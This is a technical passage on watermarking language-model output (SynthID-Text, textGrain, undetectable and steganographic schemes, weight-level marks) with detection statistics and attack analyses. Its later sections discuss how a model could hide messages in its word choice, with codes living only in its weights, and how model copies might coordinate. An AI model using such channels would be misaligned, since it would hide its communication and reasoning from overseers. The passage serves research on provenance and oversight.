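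Dathathri and colleagues offer other scores that avoid this. A weighted average can count the early layers more heavily. A Bayesian score is trained on examples of marked and unmarked text to convert the bits into the probability that a given text carries the mark. They found that it detected marked text better than the plain average and used it in most of their experiments. However, it needs suitable training examples, and its output depends on an assumption about how common marked text is, whereas a simple average converts directly into a p-value.

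The detector can also leave a text unclassified. Dathathri and colleagues set this version so that, among the texts it classified, it would detect 95% of watermarked texts and wrongly flag 1% of unwatermarked ones.

### Google's tests on Gemini and Gemma

In the largest test of text quality, Google sent a random share of live Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues analysed about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

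This is strong evidence that the watermark does no damage that ordinary users notice and report. It is weaker evidence about rare errors, because the rates cover only answers that users chose to rate, and someone who copies a subtly wrong answer may well rate it as good. A smaller controlled test partly addresses this. Human raters compared marked and unmarked answers from Gemma 7B, an open-weight Google model. The 3,000 questions came from ELI5, a collection of questions that call for explanations in several sentences. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Perplexity and scores on standard benchmarks didn't change significantly either.

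The SynthID-Text paper compares tournament sampling with Aaronson's rule on two Gemma models and Mistral 7B. Both methods used the same context width and repeated context masking, so they differed only in how they chose each token. With the detection threshold set so that 1% of human-written answers scored above it, the detector found more of the texts marked with SynthID-Text than of equally long texts marked with Aaronson's rule. The gap was widest at low temperatures, where the model leaves less freedom in choosing tokens, and narrowed when entropy was high. Tournament sampling also offered a better balance between detection and variety across answers.

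On texts of 200 tokens, the distortionary version of SynthID-Text was substantially easier to detect than a soft green-list watermark with the same effect on perplexity. These comparisons support using the tournament for ordinary chatbot answers. They are weaker evidence for settings where a false accusation would do serious harm, because their threshold, which flags one human text in a hundred, is far looser than the z = 4 used in the green-list experiments.

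The watermark adds almost no delay. On Google's hardware, Gemma 7B took 15.527 milliseconds per token without it and 15.615 with 30 tournament layers, an increase of 0.57%. Aaronson's rule added 0.26% and the soft green list 0.28%. The time the tournament takes doesn't grow with the size of the model, so it would be an even smaller share of the total for a large commercial model.

### Marking text that two models write together

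Commercial services often speed up generation with speculative decoding, also called speculative sampling. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The sampler keeps the drafted tokens before the first rejection and replaces the rejected token with one drawn from a corrected distribution. The text still follows the large model's probabilities exactly, but takes fewer passes through that model to generate.

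Speculative sampling complicates watermarking because the drafts and the replacements come from different distributions. If the sampler marks a draft and then discards it, the replacement needs its own mark. Reusing the same keyed numbers would distort the result, since the rejected draft already carries information about them.

Dathathri and colleagues propose two solutions. One keeps the watermark at full strength but may accept fewer drafts, which slows the service down. The other keeps the speed but may weaken the watermark. They tested the second with Gemma 2B drafting three tokens at a time for Gemma 7B, which accepted about as many drafts as it did without a watermark.

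TextSeal2 handles the same problem by treating Aaronson's rule as a race. Each token runs along a lane of length −ln r at speed p. The first to finish is the token with the largest r^(1/p). Because the lane lengths are exponentially distributed, the distances the other tokens still have to run are distributed like new lanes, regardless of how the first race went. The sampler can therefore use these distances to run a second race for the replacement token, which is as random as it should be and still depends on the key.

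### OpenAI's textGrain

On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced textGrain, a text watermark for the European Union, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. textGrain also preserves the model's probabilities on average over keys. Its distinctive feature is an explicit limit on how much of each token's entropy the key may use. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes the method from OpenAI's technical report.

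The sampler first uses the key and the recent tokens to sort the vocabulary into a number of blocks. It also creates a table of keyed random numbers with one row per block and several columns, and picks one of the columns. It then works out a second table of the same shape, which says how much probability each block receives in each column. Three rules govern this second table:

- The total for each block must equal the probability that the model gave to the words in it.
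- All columns must have the same total.
- The link between blocks and columns may use up no more than a fixed fraction β of the token's entropy.

Within these limits, the sampler puts as much probability as possible on cells with high keyed numbers. This is an optimal transport problem, a calculation of how to move a given quantity from one set of places to another for the greatest total benefit.

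For the weather example, take two blocks and two columns. Suppose the keyed numbers happen to be high for "grey or cloudy" in column 1 and for "overcast or gloomy" in column 2. With a budget of about 12% of the entropy, the sampler arrives at this table:

| Block | Column 1 | Column 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey or cloudy | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| overcast or gloomy | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

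If the key selects column 1, the sampler picks the block "grey or cloudy" with probability 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. It divides this probability within the block in the model's own proportions, so "grey" gets about 0.73. If the key selects column 2, the probability of the block is 0.30. Both columns are equally likely over random keys, so the block's average probability is 0.55, the same as the model assigns it.

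The key removes about 0.19 of the 1.65 bits of entropy here. The remaining randomness is new on each run, so the same prompt can still produce different answers under the same key. With β = 0, the two columns would be identical and the text would carry no watermark. In a forced choice like "Mathematica", there is hardly any entropy, so the sampler barely changes the token probabilities.

The detector recomputes the blocks, the keyed numbers and the selected column. For each token in the text, it looks up the number for the block that contains the token, converts it to a value Y between 0 and 1, and adds −ln(1 − Y) to the total. This is the score from Aaronson's scheme applied to blocks instead of single tokens.

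OpenAI says that textGrain "matched or exceeded" other approaches, including SynthID-Text, but warns that good results under ideal conditions do not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use (Engadget, *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*). *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) gives OpenAI's detection rates as about 80% for 200-token texts and 95% for 400-token texts, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Results were weaker for mathematical content and edited text.

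### How the schemes compare

Sander and colleagues compared textGrain and SynthID-Text on answers to ELI5 questions from Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model. Schemes that make answers less varied can be easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted all the schemes to produce equally varied text. The table shows how many watermarked 200-token answers the detectors caught while wrongly flagging 1 in 1,000 unwatermarked texts.

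| Method | Ordinary sampling | Speculative decoding | Keeps the speed of speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% | Yes |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% | Yes |
| AutoMark | 91% | 60% | Yes |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% | Yes |
| textGrain with its own procedure for drafts | – | 84% | No, about 5% fewer tokens per round |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% | Yes |

The margins of error range from 1 to 6 percentage points, so the small differences under ordinary sampling mean little. On this evidence, textGrain performs about as well as SynthID-Text under ordinary sampling and better under speculative decoding, which is consistent with OpenAI's own claim. However, the comparison comes from a competitor, Meta, whose researchers chose how to combine the rival schemes with speculative decoding. In their setup, about a third of the tokens were replacements, and the rival schemes marked the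 last token of each round with a separate key.

The table also shows how much the detection rate depends on how a service runs its model. For the same watermark on the same model, the rate fell from 89% to 50% when a smaller model drafted the tokens. Laboratory tests under ordinary sampling may therefore overstate how well a detector will work on a commercial service.

Solving the optimal transport problem also slows generation, because the sampler has to wait for the model's probabilities and the model then has to wait for the chosen token. Sander and colleagues measured an extra 1 to 3 milliseconds per token in their own implementation of textGrain and 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds in a minimal version.

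Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee study what happens after people edit the text. They assume that only some tokens still carry the mark and ask when any detector could find it, as the text grows longer and both the surviving share and the model's freedom shrink. For a text of n tokens, let the surviving share be about n^(−p), and let the probability that the model leaves for anything but its favourite token be about n^(−q). (Here p is an exponent, not a token's probability.) Detection is possible under these conditions:

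- textGrain with a fixed number of columns: p + q < 1/2
- Aaronson's rule: 2p + q < 1

When the model has plenty of freedom, q is 0 and both conditions reduce to p < 1/2, so the schemes tolerate the same amount of editing. On predictable text, they differ. For an unedited text of 10,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors, textGrain reaches its limit when the model gives its most likely token a probability of about 99%, while Aaronson's rule reaches its limit at about 99.99%. This suggests that textGrain loses some of the faint signal in code, formulas and fixed phrases.

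Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute the loss to the small number of columns. They construct another scheme that takes the same amount of entropy from each token but remains detectable where textGrain does not. More columns would also help textGrain, but it would then have to solve a larger table for every token.

They also find that adding up the scores reaches textGrain's limit when the number of columns is fixed, but that the error rate falls more slowly with text length than it could. Their alternative counts how many scores exceed each of several thresholds, which helps when a few tokens carry most of the evidence. It needs only the text and the key, so OpenAI could adopt it without changing how ChatGPT writes. The results are preliminary because the paper leaves the detailed proofs to a later version and its model assumes fresh keyed numbers at every scored position, which does not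 fully match a system with one key and a finite set of contexts.

Aaronson considers removal the main technical weakness of such schemes. Paraphrasing and the emoji trick threaten them as they do green lists, and so does translating the text into French and back. Preserving the model's probabilities does not prevent this, because the detector still depends on the exact tokens.

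## Secrecy and capacity: what watermarking shares with steganography

A watermark can preserve the model's probabilities on average over keys and still be noticeable to someone who asks the same question often enough. If a service used a one-layer tournament with a fixed key, and the weather example had the same bits as in the previous section, each new answer would continue with "grey" with probability 0.725 instead of the model's 0.50. In 100 answers, an observer who knows the original model would expect 50 greys but count about 72, 4.5 standard deviations too many. Cryptographers want a watermark that an observer without the key cannot notice, however many questions the observer asks.

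### The test for undetectability

Christ and colleagues define this property through a game. A program called the distinguisher, which does not have the key, gets access to two systems. The first is always the original model. The second is either the original model again or the watermarked version. The distinguisher can send any prompts to both, choosing each one in the light of earlier answers, and then outputs a verdict, 0 or 1. The watermark is undetectable if every distinguisher D that runs in reasonable time satisfies:

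|Pr[D(Model, Model) = 1] − Pr[D(Model, Watermarked) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is the length of the key, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of λ. The distinguisher's advantage therefore approaches zero as the key gets longer.

A proof of undetectability also rules out any loss of quality that an efficient test could pick up, provided the pseudorandom function is secure, because such a test would distinguish watermarked from unwatermarked text. Google's ratings of 20 million Gemini responses showed no difference, but they could have missed one.

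### How the construction works

Christ and colleagues first turn every token into a string of bits, so the sampler chooses only between 0 and 1. GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens needs about 17 bits per token. For the four weather words, two bits are enough: 00 for "grey", 01 for "overcast", 10 for "gloomy" and 11 for "cloudy".

For each bit, the key yields a number u between 0 and 1, and the sampler writes a 1 if u is no larger than the model's probability of a 1, and a 0 otherwise. The first bit is 1 ("gloomy" or "cloudy") with probability 0.20, so a u of 0.62 produces a 0. Given that 0, the second bit is 1 with probability 0.375, so a u of 0.31 produces a 1, and the word is "overcast".

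The detector gives each 1 a score of ln(1/u) and each 0 a score of ln(1/(1 − u)). As with Aaronson's score, the average is 1 in unmarked text and higher in marked text, here by an amount that depends only on the entropy H of the choice in bits:

average score = 1 + ln 2 × H

For the weather example, the excess comes to about 1.14 per word.

Aaronson's rule always gives the same answer to the same prompt. To avoid this, the sampler starts each answer with true randomness and tracks the empirical entropy it has used. Once the total reaches λ bits, the sampler takes the text written so far as a label r, and from then on uses a pseudorandom function to compute each u from the key, r and the position. With that much entropy, two answers have almost no chance of sharing a label, so the function almost never gets the same input twice. The text does not mark where the label ends, so the detector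 tries every possible beginning of the text as r.

The scheme needs entropy for this reason and for another that applies to any undetectable watermark. If an answer has low empirical entropy, the model gives it often, so an observer can measure its frequency, and any change to that frequency would reveal the watermark. For example, "Mathematica" must follow "Principia…" as often with the watermark as without it.

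The proof's guarantees require a lot of text. If λ = 128, each token is encoded in 17 bits, and every token has 1.65 bits of entropy as in the weather example, the sampler would leave about 78 tokens unmarked. It would then have to write more than 200,000 tokens before the average score passed the published detector's threshold. A provider could lower that threshold but would have to accept more false positives than the proof allows.

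Undetectability also helps an attacker when a service lets users specify how an answer begins. The attacker keeps only the first token of each answer, adds it to the beginning specified in the next query, and repeats this until the text is complete. A single token has too little entropy for a hidden mark, so the result is practically unmarked. Christ and colleagues prove that this attack works against every undetectable scheme and takes one query per token.

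*LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Abdalla and Vershynin, 2025) describes a watermark that does not rely on pseudorandom functions. For each token, the sampler randomly divides the vocabulary into two equal halves, each with its own colour, and pairs words across the halves by rank, starting with the most likely word in each. A coin flip from the key then decides which colour gains. In each pair, the word of that colour takes from its partner an amount equal to the smaller of their two probabilities. If "grey" has probability 0.50 and is paired with "overcast" at 0.30, the probability of "grey" becomes 0.80 or 0.20, which still averages 0.50. With fresh colours and coins for every token, the text has exactly its original distribution, so even unlimited computing power would not reveal the mark to someone without the key. But the key must be as long as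 the text, and inserting or deleting a token misaligns the text with the key, which disrupts detection.

### Secure steganography

Researchers had defined this kind of secrecy for hidden messages two decades earlier. In 1983, Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who plan an escape in letters that the warden reads. Encryption would not help, because the warden punishes anything that looks like code. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) showed that the prisoners can succeed if standard cryptographic tools are secure.

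In one definition of secure steganography, a warden can sample as many innocent letters as he likes. He then faces a system that either hides messages he chooses in its letters or ignores them and produces ordinary letters of the same length. The scheme is secure if he can hardly tell which it is doing. Christ and colleagues note that applying this definition to watermarks gives undetectability.

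Hopper and colleagues also analyse a simple way to send messages. To send one bit, Alice draws a word as usual and uses the key and a counter to compute a pseudorandom bit for it. If the computed bit matches the one she wants to send, she keeps the word. Otherwise she draws again. Bob recomputes the bits from the words and uses an error-correcting code to correct any wrong bits.

If Alice redraws at most once and always accepts the second draw, the probability of "grey", averaged over keys, stays at 0.50. She keeps the first word half the time and takes the second otherwise, and both draws follow the model's probabilities. If she drew until she succeeded, the probability would fall to about 0.38. The conference version of the paper allowed many redraws, and the full version includes a correction to the construction.

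With at most two draws, Alice sends the right bit 65.9% of the time in the weather example. The first layer of a SynthID-Text tournament has the same share of 1s because a tournament layer is equivalent to a steganographic encoder that always sends a 1. If Alice always wants to send a 1, a word with bit g ends up with probability p(1 + g − P1), which is the tournament formula from the previous section.

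The two settings differ in what information the encoder and decoder have. Alice can only sample, and her method needs every block of text to have a minimum entropy above 1 bit, so no single outcome may reach a probability of one half. "Grey" narrowly breaks this rule, so she would have to treat several words as one block. A watermarking sampler has access to all the probabilities and can wait until enough entropy has built up, so the watermark stays hidden even when a prompt has only one possible answer. But detecting the watermark is harder than decoding in some steganographic schemes, because the detector receives the text without the prompt and can't recompute the model's probabilities.

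### How much a text can hide

If Bob does know the probabilities, Alice can send far more. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, work with a stricter definition, under which texts with hidden messages must have exactly the same distribution as innocent ones. Alice first encrypts her message so that it looks like random bits. She then needs a coupling, a table that links the encrypted bits to words while keeping the correct totals for both. This one carries a single bit:

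| Encrypted bit | grey | overcast | gloomy | cloudy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 |

To send a 0, Alice writes "grey". To send a 1, she picks one of the other words, choosing "overcast" 60% of the time. The encrypted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the warden sees each word with its usual probability. Bob reads the bit without error. If Alice used the same word probabilities for both bits, the text would look just as innocent but carry no information.

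Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that an encoding is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling, a joint probability distribution over messages and texts that preserves the distribution of each. The secure encodings that send the most information come from the couplings with the lowest joint entropy, the total uncertainty about the message and text together. Finding such a coupling is computationally hard in general, but fast approximation algorithms get within one bit of the minimum entropy.

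The method was tested with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by hiding random 80-bit strings using such tables, built token by token. The distribution of the resulting text differed from that of ordinary text by no more than the computer's rounding error, whereas the differences for three earlier methods were many orders of magnitude greater. At its largest setting, the new method also hid more bits per token than the earlier ones, but computing the tables then took about ten times as long as running the model. The guarantee assumes that both sides know the exact distribution of ordinary text and that nobody alters the text on the way.

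The model needs no skill for any of this because it only supplies the probabilities. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) reports that an open model with 8 billion parameters is good enough to hide one coherent text inside another, and that a laptop can encode or decode a message as long as the paper's abstract in seconds.

### From a bare mark to a payload

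A provider can make any zero-bit watermark carry a payload by using several keys. With 1,024 keys, the choice of key carries 10 bits, and the detector tries every key to find the one that fits. Zamir (2024), in *Excuse me, sir?*, explains that each additional bit doubles both the detector's work and the number of chances for a false positive.

The table uses the green-list formulas to give the length at which an average marked text reaches the threshold. It assumes that half the vocabulary is green, that 65% of the tokens in marked text are green, and that the detector as a whole is allowed to flag 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

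| Payload | Keys to try | z-score needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4.0 | 178 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 5.4 | about 330 |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 6.5 | about 480 |
| 40 bits | about 1 trillion | 8.4 | about 780 |

The text gets longer only gradually, but the search soon becomes impractical. Zamir avoids it by sending the payload one symbol at a time, using the scheme of Christ and colleagues:

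1. The sampler feeds the next symbol of the payload into the pseudorandom function along with the key and the position, and uses the result to draw the text.
2. After every draw, it computes the detection score that each possible symbol would have so far.
3. Once one symbol's score passes a threshold, that symbol counts as received and the scores start again from zero.
4. If the wrong symbol got there first, the sampler next sends a "backspace" that deletes it.

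The decoder needs the key but neither the prompt nor the model. It computes the same scores on the finished text as the sampler, so the sampler can always compute what the decoder will read. Because the sampler can backspace, the threshold can be low, and the payload grows in proportion to the length of the text. No undetectable method can make the payload grow faster than that, because the payload cannot exceed the empirical entropy.

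In Zamir's example, Llama 2 hides the 10-bit payload "OZ" in about 150 words of an email asking a professor for an easier exam. The journal version, *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (2024), shows a decoding in which the first symbol appears only after almost 50 words. The rate is much lower than couplings achieve, partly because the decoder does not have the probabilities. The implementation hides only a single answer from a distinguisher, although the theory covers many. The scheme also has little protection against edits, a problem that Zamir leaves open.

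"OZ" could be the initials of the student, who meant to send the email anonymously. Zamir warns that a service could hide a user's name, the time or the prompt in the same way. A payload can thus reveal who asked for a text, while a bare mark reveals which system wrote it. If both are undetectable, the user can't tell which one a text carries. A provider can also identify people without a special multi-bit scheme, by giving every customer a separate key. A detector that tries 1,024 keys can tell 1,024 customers apart.

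### When the policy and the sampler both use the entropy

In the schemes above, the sampler hides the signal. If the policy also hides a message in its choice of words, the two signals compete for the same entropy. The derivation below is original to this report.

Let M be a message that steers the policy's choice of the next token X and that an outside reader does not know. For each possible message, the policy gives the sampler a different set of probabilities. The reader sees only their average, whose entropy is H(X). The mutual information I(X;M), which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues use to measure how much a text transmits, is the uncertainty about one quantity that disappears once the other is known. It is symmetric, so I(X;M) = H(X) − H(X|M), and therefore:

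H(X) = I(X;M) + H(X|M)

The first term is the information the token carries about the message. The second is the randomness left in the token once the policy has chosen a message, and the sampler can use only this randomness for the watermark.

If four words look equally likely to the reader, H(X) is 2 bits. When the secret bit is 0, the policy gives the first two words a probability of 0.445 each and the other two 0.055 each. When the bit is 1, it does the reverse. To the reader, every word still has a probability of 0.25. Each token carries 0.5 bits of the message, which leaves 1.5 bits of entropy for the sampler to use.

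With the score of Christ and colleagues, the signal per token is ln 2 times the remaining entropy, while the noise in unmarked text stays the same. The text needed for a given z-score therefore grows with the inverse square of what is left:

| Bits per token spent on the message | Bits left for the sampler | Excess score per token | Text needed for the same z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.39 | 1× |
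| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.04 | 1.8× |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.69 | 4× |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 16× |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | No length is enough |

The same equation holds for a whole text if X stands for all of its tokens. A policy could make room for both signals by writing more varied text, but the text would then no longer match the innocent distribution. Perfect security requires that match and therefore fixes H(X), so every bit the policy uses leaves one bit less for the sampler.

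The language model and the watermark both use the text's entropy, but the model has the advantage because it sets the probabilities before the sampler applies the watermark. A non-distortionary watermark preserves those probabilities when averaged over keys, including any changes the model made to encode a message, so it doesn't erase the message. A weak watermark doesn't prove that a message exists, since much ordinary text also has little entropy.

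A positive I(X;M) does not imply intent, because it includes accidental leaks as well as deliberate codes. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that harmless answers carry some information about a secret in the prompt even when the model correctly refuses to reveal it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), a model told to actively hide the word "patience" leaked information about it by writing about a furious day trader smashing furniture.

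### Who controls the channel

The same mathematics applies to a provenance mark and a secret message. They differ in who chooses the payload, who holds the key and who knows that the channel exists.

| Use | Who chooses the payload | Who holds the key | Who knows of the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced zero-bit watermark | No one, as there is none | The provider | The public |
| Undisclosed user tag | The provider | The provider | The provider |
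| Prisoners' letters | Alice | Alice and Bob | Alice and Bob |
| Message hidden by a policy | The policy | Possibly no one; the code may be in the weights | Possibly no one |

An announced watermark and an undisclosed user tag can look identical from outside, so users depend on what the provider discloses. An auditor with access to the sampling code could check the provider's claim, because a user's name has to enter the code before it can reach the text. A language model that has learned to hide information has no such input to inspect, and both the message and the method of hiding it may exist only as patterns in the model's weights and activations.

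A policy also needs a reader that can decode the message. The forum post *How dangerous is encoded reasoning* explains that two parties without a shared key must settle on a code that each expects the other to choose by default. This could be easier for two copies of the same model than for two unrelated parties, since the copies' shared weights give them the same defaults.

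## Marks written directly into released weights

Users of an open-weight model run the sampler themselves, so the developer has to put any mark into the weights. If the developer ships marking code along with the weights instead, a user can rewrite the sampling step and get the unmarked model back with no loss of quality, as Christ, Gunn and colleagues point out in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024).

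*Mark Your LLM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates two reasons for marking an open-weight model. A developer may want to prove that a commercial service is secretly running a copy of the model, or to find out whether the model wrote a given text. A few test questions are enough for the first purpose. *EditMark* (2025), for instance, hides an owner's mark in the answers to chosen questions that have several correct answers. Such a mark doesn't appear in everyday output, so it can't establish where a text came from. The three schemes below mark everything the model writes, and none requires training the model.

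### A keyed shift of the output bias

The last layer computes each token's logit as a weighted sum of the layer's inputs plus a constant, the bias. Christ, Gunn and colleagues add a random number to every bias, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε. The list of these numbers, Δ, is the key. A token whose number is positive becomes more likely in every context, so the watermark resembles a fixed green list with a different strength for each token.

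In the weather example with ε = 0.5, one key might give these values:

| Next word | Δ | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | −0.4 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| overcast | +0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| gloomy | +0.1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| cloudy | −0.3 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The text detector adds up Δ for all the distinct tokens in a text, ignoring repetitions for the same reason as the corrected green-list test. It needs the key but not the model.

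With this key, the average Δ of the chosen word rises from −0.02 to 0.18. Averaged over all keys, it rises from 0 to about 0.15. (In general, it is ε² times the chance that two draws from the shifted probabilities give different words, so a forced choice like "Mathematica" contributes well under 0.01.) In a text written without the key, the total for T distinct tokens averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5√T. If every distinct token came from a choice as free as the weather example, the z-score would be:

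z = 0.15T / (0.5√T) = 0.3√T

| Distinct tokens | Average total in marked text | Standard deviation in unmarked text | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 30 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| 400 | 60 | 10 | 6.0 |

The score grows with the square root of T, as it does for green lists. But T counts distinct tokens, and longer texts reuse words. In the paper's experiments, responses ran to about 300 tokens, and the vast majority had fewer than 100 distinct ones.

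Christ and colleagues tested the scheme on two OPT models with stories, essays and code. They excluded responses with fewer than 20 distinct tokens. With ε at 0.5 or more, the detector caught at least 80% of the marked responses at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. A simpler detector that only counted tokens with a positive Δ did significantly worse. Another language model rated marked and unmarked text similarly for quality, giving the unmarked text about 60 points out of 100. Because the unmarked text scored so low, the test leaves some doubt about how much the edit would damage a better model.

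### What the proof assumes about the attacker

The paper's main theorem estimates how far an attacker who doesn't know the mark must move the biases to remove it. The biases can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per token. Adding the mark moves this point by about ε√n, where n is the vocabulary size, and removing it means moving the point back along the same line. An attacker who doesn't know the direction will probably waste almost all of the movement, because a random direction in a space with so many dimensions is nearly at right angles to the right one. According to the theorem, the attacker has to move the point by roughly εn/√(log n). For a vocabulary of 50,000, ignoring constant factors, the developer moves the biases by about 224ε and the attacker has to move them by more than 10,000ε, which would ruin the model.

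All of this assumes that an attacker who sees the marked biases can infer only that the original values follow a normal distribution centred on the marked ones. *OpenMarkX* (2025) points to a simple case where this fails. Many open models have no output bias, so a user who finds one can tell that someone added it. The user then knows that the original values were zero and can restore the original model exactly by deleting the bias vector.

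The theorem about detecting the mark in text also assumes that the attacker changes only the biases, that the plausible tokens have roughly similar probabilities at a fixed share of positions, and that the shifts of the tokens that appear are independent of one another. Abdalla and Vershynin call the result "partially rigorous" and consider some of these conditions hard to verify. The bound is loose at practical settings. For ε = 0.3, it limits the probability of a missed detection to exp(−0.0081T), which is about 37% for T = 125 distinct tokens.

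Christ and colleagues also simulated an attacker who adds more random noise to the biases. When the noise was as strong as the mark, detection stayed above 80% for ε of 0.6 or more. With noise twice as strong and ε = 1, the quality score fell to zero, while the detector still flagged at least half the texts. These results support the geometric argument, but adding random noise is a weak attack compared with deleting the vector.

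Abdalla and Vershynin propose drawing a new perturbation for every token, from a distribution chosen so that learning the key would require solving a problem that computer scientists conjecture to be hard. This gives a clearer reason to expect the key to stay secret. However, a downloaded file contains one fixed set of biases, so new perturbations would have to come from an extra step that the user runs and could skip.

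### OpenStamp: green lists that depend on meaning

OpenStamp replaces the fixed list with shifts that depend on the context. Bakshi and colleagues build its offset to the output layer from three smaller steps, ΔW = GSP:

1. P moves the model's last internal state h into a space where passages with similar meanings lie close together.
2. S uses the position in that space to select from 254 green lists.
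3. G adds δ to the logits of the tokens on the selected list. A pseudorandom function fills each list from the secret key.

The developer fits P and S to examples, using an outside model that measures similarity of meaning. The product of the three matrices is a set of numbers added to an existing layer. S selects lists only approximately, so several are usually active at once, each at partial strength.

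The first step is meant to help the watermark survive paraphrasing. If a rewritten sentence keeps its meaning, P should produce a similar mix of lists, so more of the green tokens stay green. Without P, detection of paraphrased text from Llama-2-7B fell from 90.7% to 76.2% at a 1% false-positive rate.

The detector runs the text through the model and computes two probabilities for each token, one with the offset and one without. It then averages the logarithm of their ratio. In the first section's example, a shift of +1 raised the probability of "overcast" from 0.30 to 0.54, so that word scores ln(0.54/0.30), or about 0.58. "Grey" falls from 0.50 to 0.33 and scores −0.42. In this example, words drawn from the marked model average about +0.12, and words drawn from the original average about −0.12.

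This test uses more of the signal than counting green tokens does, and it works without the prompt. But it requires the model, the key and the original output layer. It also has no universal p-value, because the typical score of unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it. The developer has to set a threshold by testing sample texts, and the test could make more false accusations than expected on kinds of writing missing from those samples.

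Bakshi and colleagues describe the loss of quality as minimal. The marked model's accuracy on three standard benchmarks was statistically indistinguishable from the unmarked model's, but all three benchmarks are multiple-choice and hardly test free writing. However, perplexity rose by 15%, 16%, 21% and 48% on four other models, with the largest increase on SmolLM2-1.7B, the smallest of the four.

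### GaussMark: noise tested through gradients

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) marks a model by adding a little noise to a single weight matrix in one of its middle layers. The noise ξ is the key, and each of its entries is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Nobody designs which words the noise will make more likely, since its effect passes through all the later layers before it reaches the logits.

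To test a text, the detector calculates the gradient g of the text's log-probability with respect to the edited weights. The gradient shows how each weight would have to change to make this particular text more likely. If the marked model wrote the text, g should lean slightly towards ξ, because the model's weights had moved in that direction when it wrote. The test statistic measures the lean:

ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (σ‖g‖)

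The numerator multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. Dividing by σ and the length of g removes the effect of scale.

If the text doesn't depend on the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution exactly, no matter who wrote it. The developer can therefore read ψ like the green-list z-score. The proof assumes only that the model is differentiable. It doesn't assume that tokens are independent, as the green-list test does, so repeated phrases don't invalidate the result. However, the guarantee is an average over keys, and a released model keeps one key permanently. Similar texts have similar gradients, so any false positives may cluster in one kind of writing.

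Block and colleagues can prove much less about how often the test detects marked text. Their main result assumes that the logits depend linearly on the edited weights. This is exactly true for the last layer and roughly true for a middle layer if the noise is small.

The same test could be applied to the output bias. Each token would then contribute its own Δ minus the average Δ under the model's probabilities at that position, so "overcast" in the table above would contribute 0.6 − (−0.02) = 0.62. The text detector of Christ and colleagues doesn't subtract this average, because calculating it requires the model. The detector therefore works without the weights but is somewhat less accurate.

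Marked and unmarked versions of three models performed about equally on language tasks and school mathematics. The largest drop was in Llama 3.1-8B, which solved 63.0% of the mathematics problems without the mark and 61.1% with it, a difference within the margin of error. When GPT-4o compared answers from the two versions of that model, it preferred the marked one 45% of the time, just below the range of 46% to 54% for the unmarked model against itself. These results partly reflect the researchers' choice of a layer and noise level that would preserve benchmark scores.

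GaussMark doesn't slow down generation, and testing 1,000 tokens takes less than a second. On Llama 3.1-8B, the test kept significant detection power after random changes to half of the tokens, though at a loose threshold of p = 0.05. Some signal also survived translation into French and back. Block and colleagues acknowledge that their method generally needs longer texts than several sampler-level schemes do.

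### How the three compare

Bakshi and colleagues tested all three schemes on 200-token texts from Llama-2-7B. The false-positive rate is 1% in every row except the one for code, where it is 0.1%.

| Test | Output bias | OpenStamp | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| News-like text, unedited | 99.4% | 99.8% | 84.6% |
| The same, paraphrased by a language model | 72.4% | 90.7% | 55.0% |
| News-like text after instruction tuning | 96.5% | 100% | 77.5% |
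| Answers to instructions after instruction tuning | 70.7% | 69.9% | 30.1% |
| Python code | 72.0% | 92.3% | 29.4% |

The settings in the table distort the text by different amounts. At comparable perplexity, the detection rate on unedited texts was 99.9% for OpenStamp, about 87% for the output bias and about 50% for GaussMark. OpenStamp's developers ran this comparison, and GaussMark depends heavily on the choice of layer and noise level, so a better choice might narrow the gap. Some of the gap also comes from the detector. When they rescored GaussMark's texts with their own likelihood test, detection at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rose from 73.7% to 92.2%, but their test, unlike GaussMark's, does not give an exact p-value.

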